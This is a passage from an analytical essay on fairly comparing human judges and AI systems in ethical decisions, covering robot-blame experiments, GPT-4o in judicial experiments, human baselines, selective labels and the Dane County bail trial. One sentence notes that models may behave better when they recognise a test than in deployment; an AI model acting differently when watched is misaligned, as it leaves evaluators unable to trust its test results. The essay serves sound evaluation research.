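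Armies might also fight more often if they could do so without risking their own soldiers, so a fair comparison would have to include the decision to attack. Suppose that 4% of attacks by soldiers and 2% of attacks by robots are unlawful. If an army carries out 100 attacks with soldiers but 300 with robots, unlawful attacks rise from four to six, even though the robots are twice as good by Arkin's measure.

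Another worry is that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a robot does, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. A shared software fault could also affect a whole fleet at once. These are reasons to require machines to do more than slightly outperform people on average. Arkin's argument is conditional, and DARPA's ASIMOV programme has not yet shown that any weapon meets the condition.

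### How people judge the same choice by a person and a machine

Unlike studies that use blind ratings, some experiments tell some participants that a person performed an act and tell others that a machine performed the same act. Any difference between the two groups' ratings then comes from the label.

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants judged an agent who could sacrifice one person to save several, and they expected the sacrifice more of a robot than of a human. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) reports three more studies, in which doing nothing let four people die and acting killed one. People blamed robots more for doing nothing and humans more for acting. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) reports similar blame for robots in Japan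 and the United States.

In three studies of a national-security dilemma, reported in *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz found that people applied the same norms to humans and machines but blamed them differently, apparently because they saw different justifications for what each had done.

Dilemmas of this kind can confuse a concern for consequences with a preference for acting. *Comparing ethical decision making between human and machine referents* (2025) tried to separate them in two studies with 12 new scenarios. It used the consequences, norms and inaction model. Researchers vary whether acting does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires it. The model then assumes that a respondent follows the consequences with probability *C*, otherwise follows the norm with probability *N*, and otherwise prefers inaction with probability *I*. If a norm forbids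 a beneficial act, the chance that the respondent endorses it is

*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

For example, with *C* at 0.3, *N* at 0.4 and *I* at 0.5, the chance is 51%. If *I* rises to 1, the chance falls to 30%, although the respondent cares about consequences and norms as much as before.

Participants in these studies preferred machines to humans for utilitarian decisions. In the first study, they were also more willing to accept a norm violation by a human than by a machine. Participants who tended to prefer inaction were more likely to endorse a beneficial act if a machine performed it. The second study largely replicated the first, but suggested that yes-or-no answers miss some of the variation in people's judgements.

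*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which the agent had to choose whom to rescue and did not have the option of doing nothing. People thought better of a robot that saved one innocent accident victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident. So people do not simply want robots to save the greatest number.

In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) had participants handle drone missions in search and rescue and in defence with either a human or an AI expert. The expert either advised the participant or made decisions that the participant could veto. Participants considered the human expert more morally trustworthy but the AI more capable, and they accepted the AI's advice and decisions more often. They also held the AI less responsible than the human expert, and assigned part of the responsibility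 to the AI's programmers and sellers.

The machine's role matters as well. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found across nine studies that people were averse to machines making legal, medical, military and driving decisions. But Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found that people preferred AI when the task was to enforce a moral rule that someone else had set. Participants read about a company that put either an AI or a person in charge of ethical compliance, then rated their intention to buy from it on a seven-point scale. When the company was a bank, the rating also covered whether the agent's actions seemed appropriate.

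| Product and number of participants | AI in charge | Person in charge | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes, 259 | 4.88 | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| Milk, 203 | 5.14 | 4.64 | 0.42 |
| T-shirts, 193 | 4.86 | 4.48 | 0.32 |
| Banking, 299 | 5.24 | 4.21 | 0.73 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. At 0.26, a randomly chosen participant from the AI group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 57% of the time, and at 0.73 about 70% of the time. In the banking study, participants also suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36), which statistically accounted for part of its advantage. In a further experiment, some of the 601 participants were told that the agent had previously put profit before ethics. Even then, they suspected the AI less than the person (4.84 against 5.34).

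The scenarios made the comparison easier for the AI by stressing that the company's executives had a financial reason to break the rules. An independent human inspector might have done better. Nyilasy and colleagues state that they measured what observers infer, not whether people or machines comply more.

### Why these attitudes do not settle the matter

Some of these attitudes depend on mistaken beliefs about people. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a representative German sample that expected human experts to get 20 to 30% of predictions about reoffending or unpaid loans wrong, which is probably too optimistic. The same sample wanted machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time. In a US sample, the median driver claimed to be among the best 25% and thought two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People might accept more errors from machines if they learned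 how often humans fail.

Attitudes also depend on the type of harm. People usually blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, but when a car and its driver both fail to prevent a crash, they blame the driver more. They are less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a person does, perhaps because they suspect the person of doing it on purpose. If standards were based on outrage, an employer could discriminate more by using software, even though the rejected applicants would lose the same jobs.

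Malice is a good reason to blame someone for past conduct, but a required level of performance determines how much harm an institution will allow in future. A judge who jails a harmless defendant out of spite deserves more blame than a formula that makes a mistake, but a court could still want to reduce both kinds of mistake equally.

The same caution applies to arguments that a strict standard is bad for everyone. The Psychologist, a British magazine, quotes researchers who warn that demanding more transparency from algorithms that are more accurate but hard to understand may harm social welfare. The magazine responds that the words "more accurate" matter, and that someone has to provide clear evidence of that accuracy in each field.

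Public attitudes still matter because they can reveal a harm that the evaluator left out, such as the feeling that nobody listened, and because they affect whether people will use a machine. The people most exposed to the decisions may also disagree with the majority. Bonnefon and colleagues cite growing evidence that groups who expect human bias are the least opposed to letting machines decide. If a court held machines to a stricter standard to satisfy everyone else, judges whom those groups distrust could continue to decide their cases.

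## Giving every decision-maker the same cases

A court that holds a judge and a machine to the same standard still compares them unfairly if one gets easier cases, fuller files or more time. A fair comparison needs a matched decision set, in which every decision-maker gets the same or comparable cases, information and options. Researchers can build one in a laboratory by giving everyone the same files. Institutions rarely have one because they do not assign cases to people and machines at random.

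### A machine that gets the hard cases

Suppose staff at a benefits office decide 1,000 claims and its software decides another 1,000. A claim is easy if the applicant has one job and complete papers, and hard otherwise. Staff dislike the hard claims, so most of them go to the software.

| | Errors on easy claims | Errors on hard claims | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 of 800 (5%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
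| Software | 6 of 200 (3%) | 200 of 800 (25%) | 206 of 1,000 (20.6%) |

The software has a lower error rate than the staff on both easy and hard claims, yet its overall error rate is twice theirs. An office that compared only the overall rates would scrap the better decision-maker. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

To correct for the difference, an evaluator can work out how each would do on one common mix of claims:

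adjusted error rate = Σ *wₖeₖ*,

where *wₖ* is the share of claims at difficulty *k* in the common mix and *eₖ* is the decision-maker's error rate at that difficulty. If half the claims are hard, the staff have an adjusted rate of 17.5% and the software 14%. On the mix that the staff actually had, the software would make errors in 7.4% of claims against their 10%. The sensible choice is the mix that the office expects in future, and it matters most when neither side is better throughout. If the software got 35% of hard claims wrong instead of 25%, it would beat the staff only where fewer than about 29% of claims were hard.

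Reweighting works only if each decision-maker has handled some cases of each kind. We could not use it to estimate how Kentucky's automatic release rule would do on high-risk defendants, because the rule never handles any. The evaluator also has to grade difficulty from facts recorded before anyone decided. If the office called a claim hard whenever the staff had got it wrong, the staff would fail every hard claim by definition. And if staff hand the most confusing of the hard claims to the software, the software's hard claims will still be harder than theirs after reweighting.

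An uneven mix of cases also makes the comparison less precise. With easy and hard claims weighted equally, the software leads by 3.5 percentage points. But the staff decided only 200 hard claims and the software only 200 easy ones, so the 95% margin of error is about 3.8 points and the true difference could be zero. If the office had randomly assigned 500 claims of each kind to each side, the margin would have been about 3.0 points. Random assignment would also have tended to balance differences in difficulty that nobody recorded.

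### The written file and the hearing

Matching information is harder because people and machines normally learn about a case in different ways. At a bail hearing, a defendant can explain that he missed his last court date because he was in hospital, but a formula receives only the fact that he missed it. The judge in the Dane County trial likewise had information that the score did not use.

An evaluator can give a judge and a machine the same typed file, but this takes away much of what the judge normally sees and hears. If she does badly under those conditions, it doesn't follow that the machine should replace her in the courtroom. The evaluator can instead let each use the information it would normally have. If the judge then does better, the reason may be that she knew something relevant that the machine didn't, rather than that she reasons better.

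| | Written file only | File and hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 18% | 14% |
| Machine | 15% | 12%, with a transcript |

In the first column, where the judge and the machine see the same file, the machine makes better use of it. A court choosing between its two available procedures should compare the error rates of the judge at the hearing (14%) and the machine reading the file (15%), and keep the judge. Neither comparison includes the best option, which is to give the machine a transcript. Testing all four versions would show how much of the difference comes from the decision-maker and how much from the information. The hearing might also do harm. If the judge's error rate rose to 20% after she met the defendants, the court would have reason to worry about what she was responding to.

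A human and a machine may take different information from identical files. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a newsletter article, describes an image classifier that had learned to recognise skin cancer partly by the ruler in the photograph, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. A doctor would ignore the ruler. A bail file could contain a similar clue, such as a form that clerks attach only when a defendant is already in jail. The machine would score well in the test but fail in a court that used different forms.

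### Actions, time, effort, instructions and attempts

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested, using cases such as babies' knowledge of gravity. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface, so their clumsy hands apparently hide what they know. A difference in performance between a human and a machine may likewise come from a limit that affects only one of them.

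The available actions can also limit a decision-maker. Image classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they sometimes label patterns of visual noise as, for example, a crossword puzzle. This seems like a mistake no person would make, but when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the list, their choices agreed with the machine's more often than chance would predict. In court, a judge may be able to order supervised release while a formula can choose only between release and cash bail. An evaluator who overlooked this might mistake the formula's lack of a milder option for harshness. The freedom to decline cases also distorts results, because whoever avoids the awkward cases will seem more accurate. This can happen when recruiters choose when to use a program's recommendations.

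A decision-maker given less time than the others may seem to have poor judgement when it was only rushed. Firestone cites game-playing programs that see the whole map at once and react faster than any human. Their strange strategies may come from these advantages rather than from a different way of thinking. Similarly, people with little incentive to try may seem less skilled than they are. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, describes a study by Ayers and colleagues that compared ChatGPT with doctors who had answered 195 questions on a Reddit forum. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers and 22% of the doctors' answers to be good or very good. Doctors who write on a public forum in their spare time may take far more care with their own patients, so the result does not show that ChatGPT gives better advice than a doctor at work.

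Different instructions can make one side appear to have better values. Suppose a program is set to release everyone with less than a one-in-three chance of offending, while a judge is told only to decide as usual. If an evaluator scores both against that threshold, the program will do better because the judge was not told about it.

Extra attempts can make a weak decision-maker look strong. For example, suppose a model picks the right one of two options 60% of the time and its attempts are independent. If the evaluator gives it five attempts at each case and counts any right answer as a success, it will score 99% and beat a person who is right 80% of the time on a single attempt. But someone would have to know the answer already to pick out the right attempt. Without that knowledge, the evaluator could take a majority vote among the five, which would be right only 68% of the time.

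Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison fairer. Testers can give machines human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did by passing images through a model of the retina before a classifier processed them. Alterations that fooled this classifier also fooled people who saw the images briefly. Testers can also give people machine limits, as in the experiment with labels. Finally, they can give each side a task that suits it. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses when the patch shrinks past a critical size. Machines' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches. Funke and colleagues found that it collapsed as people's did when the machines selected their own patches, so the apparently deep difference came from the choice of patches.

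Some differences remain under fair conditions. Kim and colleagues tested nine image classifiers on whether two shapes were the same, a two-choice task that people find trivial, and all nine performed at or near chance. Those networks are old, but a gap that remains under fair conditions is still better evidence of a real difference in ability.

Firestone wants to compare minds, but a court choosing a procedure needs to know which arrangement will serve defendants better. If a machine reads a 500-page file in seconds and a judge has 20 minutes, the machine's speed is an advantage to the court, and a test that slowed the machine down would hide it. The evaluator should therefore equalise time only when the aim is to learn who judges better. Unequal attempts and secret instructions are harder to justify, unless the same inequality will exist once the system is in use.

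### GPT-4o and the federal judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tried to match these conditions by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. Spamann and Kloehn (2016) reported that experiment in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*. The original sample was 32 judges, though later papers count 31.

Spamann and Kloehn's *Online Appendix* (2026) reproduces what the judges saw. Each played an appeal judge at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers to an allied force in Bosnia while knowing that it was attacking civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. Both sides agreed that he had not directed his help specifically at those crimes. The appeal depended on whether the law required this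 for a conviction. The judges, who were unpaid, had 50 minutes with a statement of agreed facts, two short briefs, and links to the trial judgment, the tribunal's statute and an earlier appeal decision.

The researchers varied the earlier decision and the general, which produced four versions of the case, and each judge saw one. The earlier decision either required specific direction, which favoured acquittal, or rejected that requirement, which favoured conviction. The general was either a Croat who expressed deep regret and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who told the court he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died.

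The defendant influenced the judges more than the precedent did, although law professors had predicted the opposite. Seven of the 17 judges who had the Croatian general upheld his conviction, compared with six of the eight who had the Serbian general and a precedent in his favour. The precedent hardly seemed to matter among the judges with the Croatian general, since three of six upheld the conviction when it favoured him and four of 11 when it did not.

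Unlike the judges' decisions, GPT-4o's were strongly affected by the precedent and not by the defendant's character. Posner and Saran (2025) tried to make the model behave more like the judges by telling it to consider sympathy and by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which a chatbot drafted and they edited, attributes this to the model's architecture. A few failed prompts can't establish that, because the cause could equally be the model's training, and a prompt they didn't try might have worked.

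Without a reference standard, nobody can say whether the difference reflects an error by GPT-4o or by the judges. The researchers deliberately chose weak precedents. In one, the court made its remark about specific direction while defining another offence. The other concerned an accused who belonged to the same army as the perpetrators. Several judges gave such reasons for setting the precedent aside, and a careful lawyer could agree with them. Following the precedent shows that GPT-4o is consistent but not that it was right.

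GPT-4o's disregard for the general's character is easier to defend, because remorse after a war has no bearing on whether someone aided a crime during it. If the choice of defendant affected the verdicts, some judges would have decided differently had they seen the other general. But no individual verdict can be shown to be wrong, because each judge saw only one of the two men. The generals also differed in nationality and in the towns where the crimes took place, so some judges may have been responding to what they knew about the war.

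Some of the noise comes from the test conditions. In three of the 25 responses counted above, the judge's written reasons support the opposite verdict to the one recorded. Correcting them would raise the totals from seven to nine of 17 for the Croatian general and from six to seven of eight for the Serbian one, but leave the gap about as wide. The time limit was also a problem for some judges, though not for GPT-4o. One wrote only that there was not enough time to form a judgment, which is counted in the data as a vote against conviction. Another upheld the conviction but wrote that the outcome "could have been completely different" with the usual time for review.

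Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same appeal to 91 students at elite US law schools. Like GPT-4o, the students responded to the precedent and not to the defendant. Posner treats this resemblance as a warning, asking in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument is weaker than it sounds because students may be unfit to judge for lack of experience with witnesses and crowded court lists, which the appeal didn't test. Posner also suggests that experienced judges depart from rules because they see when a rule would cause injustice. That may be true, but the experiment provides no independent evidence that their departures led to more just verdicts. A panel could provide some by reviewing the verdicts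 and reasons without knowing which general was involved.

### The road accident case

Posner and his collaborators later tried language models on a second case, which Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident with links to more than one US state. Klerman and Spamann varied the state where the court sat, the state where the accident happened and the parties lived, and which party was more sympathetic. Some judges had to apply a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs, while others had to apply a looser standard that selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case.

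The lecture report describes the human judges as inconsistent and occasionally wrong about the facts or the law, and the models as completely consistent and free of mistakes. A difference between the models and the judges is closer to an error here than in the war crimes case, because a rule about the place of an accident leaves little room for interpretation. In a 2021 version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Under the looser standard, however, a model that always picks the same state may be turning the standard into a rule. The judges did something similar. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that those who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the older rule.

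Judges in the accident case also showed no sign of favouring the more sympathetic party, although there were about twice as many of them as in the war crimes case. So the first experiment does not establish that sympathy sways judges in general but not machines. Its finding about precedent has held up better. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave a similar war crimes appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and again reported no effect of precedent.

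### Who stands in for "people"

A human baseline is the performance of a group of people against which researchers measure a machine. The choice of group can change the result. In the Judge AI studies, GPT-4o looks like an outlier compared with the judges but ordinary compared with the students. Lai and colleagues found that experts rarely take part in studies of people working with AI, even when the task calls for expertise. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of the opposite problem, that critics judge machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

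Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, drew up a checklist from measurement research and applied it to 115 human baselines. They concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support many claims that a model outperforms people. They advise researchers to decide which population the baseline represents, recruit from it, and test enough people to detect the difference they care about. This advice applies to moral decisions as much as to tests of knowledge. In the war crimes experiment, one group had only six judges, so one changed vote would have moved its result by 17 percentage points.

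The judges in that experiment were volunteers at a training programme. A random sample is better but can still mislead if few people reply. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, 112 of whom responded. Of those 112, 69 (61.6%) use at least one AI tool at work, according to Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*. The share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the judges who didn't respond used AI, to 91%, if all of them did.

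Evaluators can no longer assume that a judge working as usual is deciding alone. If half the "unaided" judges consult a chatbot, researchers may wrongly conclude that adding a machine makes no difference. The war crimes experiment avoids this problem because it took place before such tools existed.

### Runs, familiar cases and real consequences

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can decide the same file differently on two occasions. A single run may therefore be a fluke. Many runs of one prompt measure how stable the model's answer is, but 31 runs are not the equivalent of 31 judges, since they all come from one system. Runs with the same wording tend to agree. If an evaluator makes *n* runs in groups of *m*, each group with its own wording, and runs within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the runs carry about as much information as

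*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 500 runs, ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 20. More runs also cannot make up for having only one case. Posner and Saran's first study used a single appeal, and neither the judges' behaviour nor the model's need be the same in a burglary or a custody dispute.

The case may also have been in the model's training data. The war crimes appeal closely follows a real one, and the results of the judges' experiment were published years before OpenAI released GPT-4o. Prior exposure can reverse a ranking. Suppose 40 of 100 test cases were in a model's training data, and it gets all of those right but only 60% of the others. It scores 76% and beats a person who scores 70% on both groups, even though the person would do better on new cases. Evaluators can write new cases with the same legal structure and compare the model's results on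 the old and new ones. Kilov and colleagues partly did this by using unpublished stories.

The judges in the experiments knew that their verdicts would not send anyone to prison, and they did not have to face the defendant, a reporter or a higher court. Lai and colleagues caution that findings from low-stakes tasks may not apply to high-stakes ones. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test than they do in use. *Evaluation Cards (2026)*, a proposal for how to report AI evaluations, includes controls for this among its items.

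When a machine runs silently alongside a working court, the mismatch remains because only the judge's decisions take effect. An evaluator can at least measure how differently judges decide when their decisions have no effect, by giving them anonymised files from their colleagues' closed cases. If their verdicts match the real ones about as often as two judges normally agree, judges' decisions in the laboratory are probably a fair guide to their decisions in court. For a machine, the nearest equivalent is a limited trial in which its decisions take effect and a person can quickly reverse them.

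### What a study should report

Laboratories already have a model for such reporting in *STREAM (ChemBio) (2025)*, a standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks how many people formed the baseline, what qualified them, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the machine's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations? (2025)* checked three developers' reports against the standard and found many of the details only some of the time. A comparison of ethical performance should state:

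1. whether it compares judgement on the same information or whole procedures with their normal information;
2. how the evaluator chose and assigned the cases, with error rates at each level of difficulty;
3. what each decision-maker could see, ask and do, including whether it could decline a case;
4. the time, incentives and exact instructions each one had;
5. who the people were, how many refused or dropped out, and whether they used AI;
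6. the version of the machine, the number of runs and wordings, and how the evaluator settled on one answer per case;
7. whether the cases or their outcomes were public before the machine's training, with separate results for new cases;
8. whether the decisions affected anyone, and whether the people or the machine could tell that they were in a test.

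## Comparing decision-makers when some outcomes are never seen

Even if a judge and a machine decide the same cases, many of the later outcomes an evaluator would use to score them are missing. If a judge releases a defendant, the court eventually learns whether he came back for his hearing and whether he was arrested again, but if she detains him, nobody learns what he would have done. This is called the selective labels problem, and lenders also have it with applicants they turn down, as do employers with candidates they don't hire.

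Missing outcomes hide a judge's false positives more than her false negatives. When she wrongly releases a defendant, the records show a new arrest or a missed hearing, so an evaluator can count the error. But the records don't distinguish the defendants she wrongly detained from those she rightly detained, so the evaluator can't count her wrongful detentions.

### Why released defendants are a poor guide

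*The Selective Labels Problem* warns that the people whose outcomes we see are not a random sample, so we cannot assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones. Suppose that 200 defendants have identical files and a formula would release them all. The judge asks each about his work, which the file does not mention, releases the 50 who have steady jobs and detains the rest. Ten of the 50 offend. An evaluator who applies that 20% rate to all 200 will predict 40 offences if the formula is used instead. If half of the other 150 would have offended, the true figure is 85. The evaluator's estimate is too low because the judge used information missing from the files to detain the riskier defendants.

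Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it lacks. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even when the files contain everything that influenced the decisions. One reason is that if judges never release anyone accused of a third armed robbery, the sample contains no such people to weight. They propose using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes. This may help when training a model, but is risky when comparing a model with judges, because it assumes that the judges are right wherever they agree.

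### Randomising the advice

Ben-Michael and colleagues (PNAS, 2025) avoid guessing at the missing outcomes. A computer makes a recommendation for every defendant, but the judge sees it in only a random subset of cases. The judge makes every decision, so a court can run the experiment even where the law forbids a machine to decide. The two groups of cases show how the judge performs alone and with the machine's advice.

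Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each arm of an invented trial.

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no offence (true negatives) | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Released, then offended (false negatives) | 90 | 100 | +10 |
| Given bail, outcome unseen | 350 | 310 | −40 |

False negatives rise by 10 in 1,000, or one percentage point. The false positives are somewhere among the people who got bail, and nobody can say how many there are in either arm. But it is possible to say how much the number changed. Let *h* be the share of defendants who would not offend if released. Random assignment makes *h* the same in both arms, apart from chance. Every harmless defendant either goes free, which is a true negative (TN), or gets bail, which is a false positive (FP). With 0 for the arm without advice and 1 for the arm with it,

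TN₀ + FP₀ = *h* = TN₁ + FP₁,

and therefore

FP₁ − FP₀ = −(TN₁ − TN₀).

In the example, true negatives rise by three percentage points, so false positives must fall by three points, whatever *h* is. The number of harmless defendants per 1,000 could be as low as 590, since the advised judge released that many without incident, or as high as 900, since 100 people offended. The judge without advice therefore made between 30 and 340 false positives, and the judge with advice made exactly 30 fewer, between 0 and 310.

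The change in weighted error is 0.01 − 0.03*L*, where *L* is the loss ratio, the harm of a needless bail order relative to that of a missed offence. Advice lowers weighted error only if *L* exceeds one third. A court should therefore show its judges the recommendation if it considers a needless bail order half as bad as a missed offence, but not if it considers the order only a quarter as bad. With only 1,000 cases in each arm, though, the margin of error on the change in false positives is about four percentage points, so a three-point fall could easily be due to chance.

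The calculation also requires that the advice affect the outcome only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this single-blinding, because the defendant must not know whether the judge saw a recommendation. If the judge tells him that the computer rated him as dangerous, he may behave more carefully, and the advice will then appear to have improved the judge's decisions.

A less obvious error can arise because the analysis leaves out some of the conditions judges set, as Ben-Michael and colleagues explain in a preprint. In Dane County, where the researchers ran their trial, judges can also order monitoring, drug tests or a ban on contacting someone. If a high score led a judge to release the same people but monitor them more closely, offending might fall even though her choices between bail and release had not changed. The analysis would then wrongly show fewer needless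 bail orders and more justified ones.

The comparison is also valid only if advice in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in other cases. The researchers kept only first arrests in the data to make this more plausible. The assumption would still fail if a judge who saw the score in half her hearings began to apply what she learned from it in the other half. Her decisions with and without the score would then look alike, even if the advice had changed both.

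### Why the machine alone gets only a range

The trial has no arm in which the machine decides, but an evaluator can work out what it would have decided in every case. Where the judge released someone for whom the machine would have set bail, the outcome is on record. Where the judge set bail and the machine would have too, both are right or both are wrong, so the unseen outcome doesn't affect the comparison. The comparison is difficult because the outcomes are also unseen for defendants whom the machine would have released but the judge did not.

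In the invented trial, the machine would release 600 of the 1,000 defendants in each arm. The table shows what happened to those defendants.

| What the judge did with the 600 | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released them, no offence | 470 | 515 |
| Released them, then they offended | 50 | 65 |
| Gave them bail, outcome unseen | 80 | 20 |

Let *x* be the number of the 600 who would offend if released. The first column shows only that *x* is between 50 and 130, because any number of the 80 might have offended. The second column puts it between 65 and 85. Since random assignment made the two arms alike, the narrower range holds for both.

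The machine alone would make *x* false negatives, compared with the judge's 90. It would correctly release 600 − *x* people, compared with her 560, so by the same reasoning as before it would make *x* − 40 more false positives than she does. That means 5 to 25 fewer false negatives and 25 to 45 more false positives. The difference in weighted error, per 1,000 defendants, is

(*x* − 90) + *L*(*x* − 40).

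If this is positive, the judge alone does better. It is positive for every possible *x* when the loss ratio is above 1, and negative for every possible *x* when the ratio is below one ninth. Between those two ratios, we cannot tell from the trial which is better, and a larger sample would not help because some outcomes would still be unobserved.

The range widens when the machine would release defendants for whom the judge set bail, but not when they disagree the other way. Its width is 1 + *L* times the number of defendants the evaluator has to leave unresolved, which is 20 here. Without the second column, that number would be 80, and the result at a ratio of 1 would run from 30 fewer errors per 1,000 to 130 more. A formula that set bail for everyone would leave no one unresolved, while a lenient formula in a strict court would leave many. The method can therefore show that a harsh machine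 does worse than the judge more easily than it can show that a lenient one does better.

### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on age and nine facts about criminal history. According to slides by Kosuke Imai, one of the researchers, a defendant gets, for example, one point for a pending charge, one for an earlier conviction and two for a single missed hearing in the past two years. A defendant with all three has four points, which puts him at level 4 of 6 for the risk of failing to appear. The PSA also has a similar scale for new crime and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime, and a further formula turns all three results into a recommendation.

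The PSA had some influence on the judge, who departed from its recommendation in 30% of cases when she did not have it and about 25% when she did. But she released 705 of 943 defendants without the PSA and 705 of 948 with it, so it affected whom she released but hardly how many. When two decision-makers release the same share of people, false positives and false negatives can only rise or fall together, because each extra harmless person released takes the place of someone who would offend. The decision-maker who makes fewer errors is then better at any loss ratio.

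The PSA score did not significantly change the judge's rate of false positives, false negatives or the two combined, either overall or within groups defined by race or by sex. The researchers call these estimates relatively precise, but a simple comparison of two arms of this size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points for the combined error rate. The trial is good evidence that the PSA did not drastically change the judge's decisions, but it can't rule out an improvement of two or three percentage points, which a busy court might well want.

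The result for the PSA alone is clearer. It would produce substantially more false positives than the judge, with no significant difference in false negatives. The raw counts show why a firm conclusion is possible despite the missing outcomes. In the arm without advice, the judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and set bail for 89 whom it would have released. Even if none of the 89 would have committed a new crime, the PSA would add false positives if more than 89 of the 195 committed none, and only about a quarter of defendants in the trial committed a new crime.

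In the published article, the judge alone is preferable to the PSA alone at loss ratios of 1.78 and above when the outcome is new crime. In the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, this threshold is 1.63 for failure to appear and 0.35 for new violent crime. Below these thresholds, the comparison is undecided. The PSA alone is not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

The low figure for violent crime is weaker support for the judge than it may seem, because violent crime was rare, at about 5% of cases in the preprint, and so almost every additional bail order counts as a false positive by that standard. Someone mainly concerned about violence would probably choose a low ratio. Philadelphia's probation department used 0.1 for homicides, and at that ratio the Dane County data do not show whether the judge or the PSA is better.

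The findings also vary between groups. For non-white defendants, the PSA alone had a significantly higher overall error rate and more false positives than the judge alone. For white defendants and for women, the data did not favour either the PSA or the judge at any loss ratio when the outcome was new crime.

The researchers also looked for cases in which the PSA might help. The best simple rule they found was to show it to the judge only when a defendant had the violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. Compared with never showing it, this would lower the error rate by about one percentage point. Having the judge follow the recommendation in those cases would lower the error rate by at least 0.4 points.

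These numbers are provisional. They cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. The records of outcomes also need sorting out:

| Share of defendants with each outcome | Published article | Preprint | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | not in the main text | 18% | 29% |
| New crime | 25% | 25% | 28% |
| New violent crime | not in the main text | 5% | 6% |

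All three describe 1,891 cases. The difference for missed hearings is large enough to cast doubt on the 1.63 figure until the researchers explain it or report the full trial.

The method also counts bail as correct even when it would not have prevented an offence. In Dane County, people who can pay the bail go free. According to the slides, 110 of the 481 people who got cash bail went on to commit a new crime. If they would have done the same without bail, the method counts 110 ineffective bail orders as correct. An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers distinguished between defendants who would offend only without bail and those who would offend either way, but this required stronger assumptions.

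### Llama 3 as the judge

The method can evaluate any rule that yields a decision for each file, so Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. They gave it the facts that go into the PSA and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It produced substantially more false positives than the judge, overall and in every group, but did not differ significantly in false negatives.

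This does not show that Llama 3 reasons worse than a judge, because the judge had more information. Llama 3 had 12 facts about each defendant, while the judge could also read a police officer's account of the arrest and hear from the defence lawyer about the defendant's family and job. The prompt may also have pushed Llama 3 towards bail. It listed one risk of setting bail, unnecessary incarceration, and three risks of release, without saying how much weight to give each. A different prompt might have made the model more lenient, but the researchers report only one.

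Llama 3 is now an old model. The data are public, so anyone could run a current model on the same files without a new trial, though that model might have seen them in training. Giving the model the police account and the lawyer's statements too would be more informative, if the court had kept them.

### Learning from lenient judges

Other researchers have used differences between judges and reached conclusions more favourable to algorithms. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' records include outcomes that go unseen under the strict ones.

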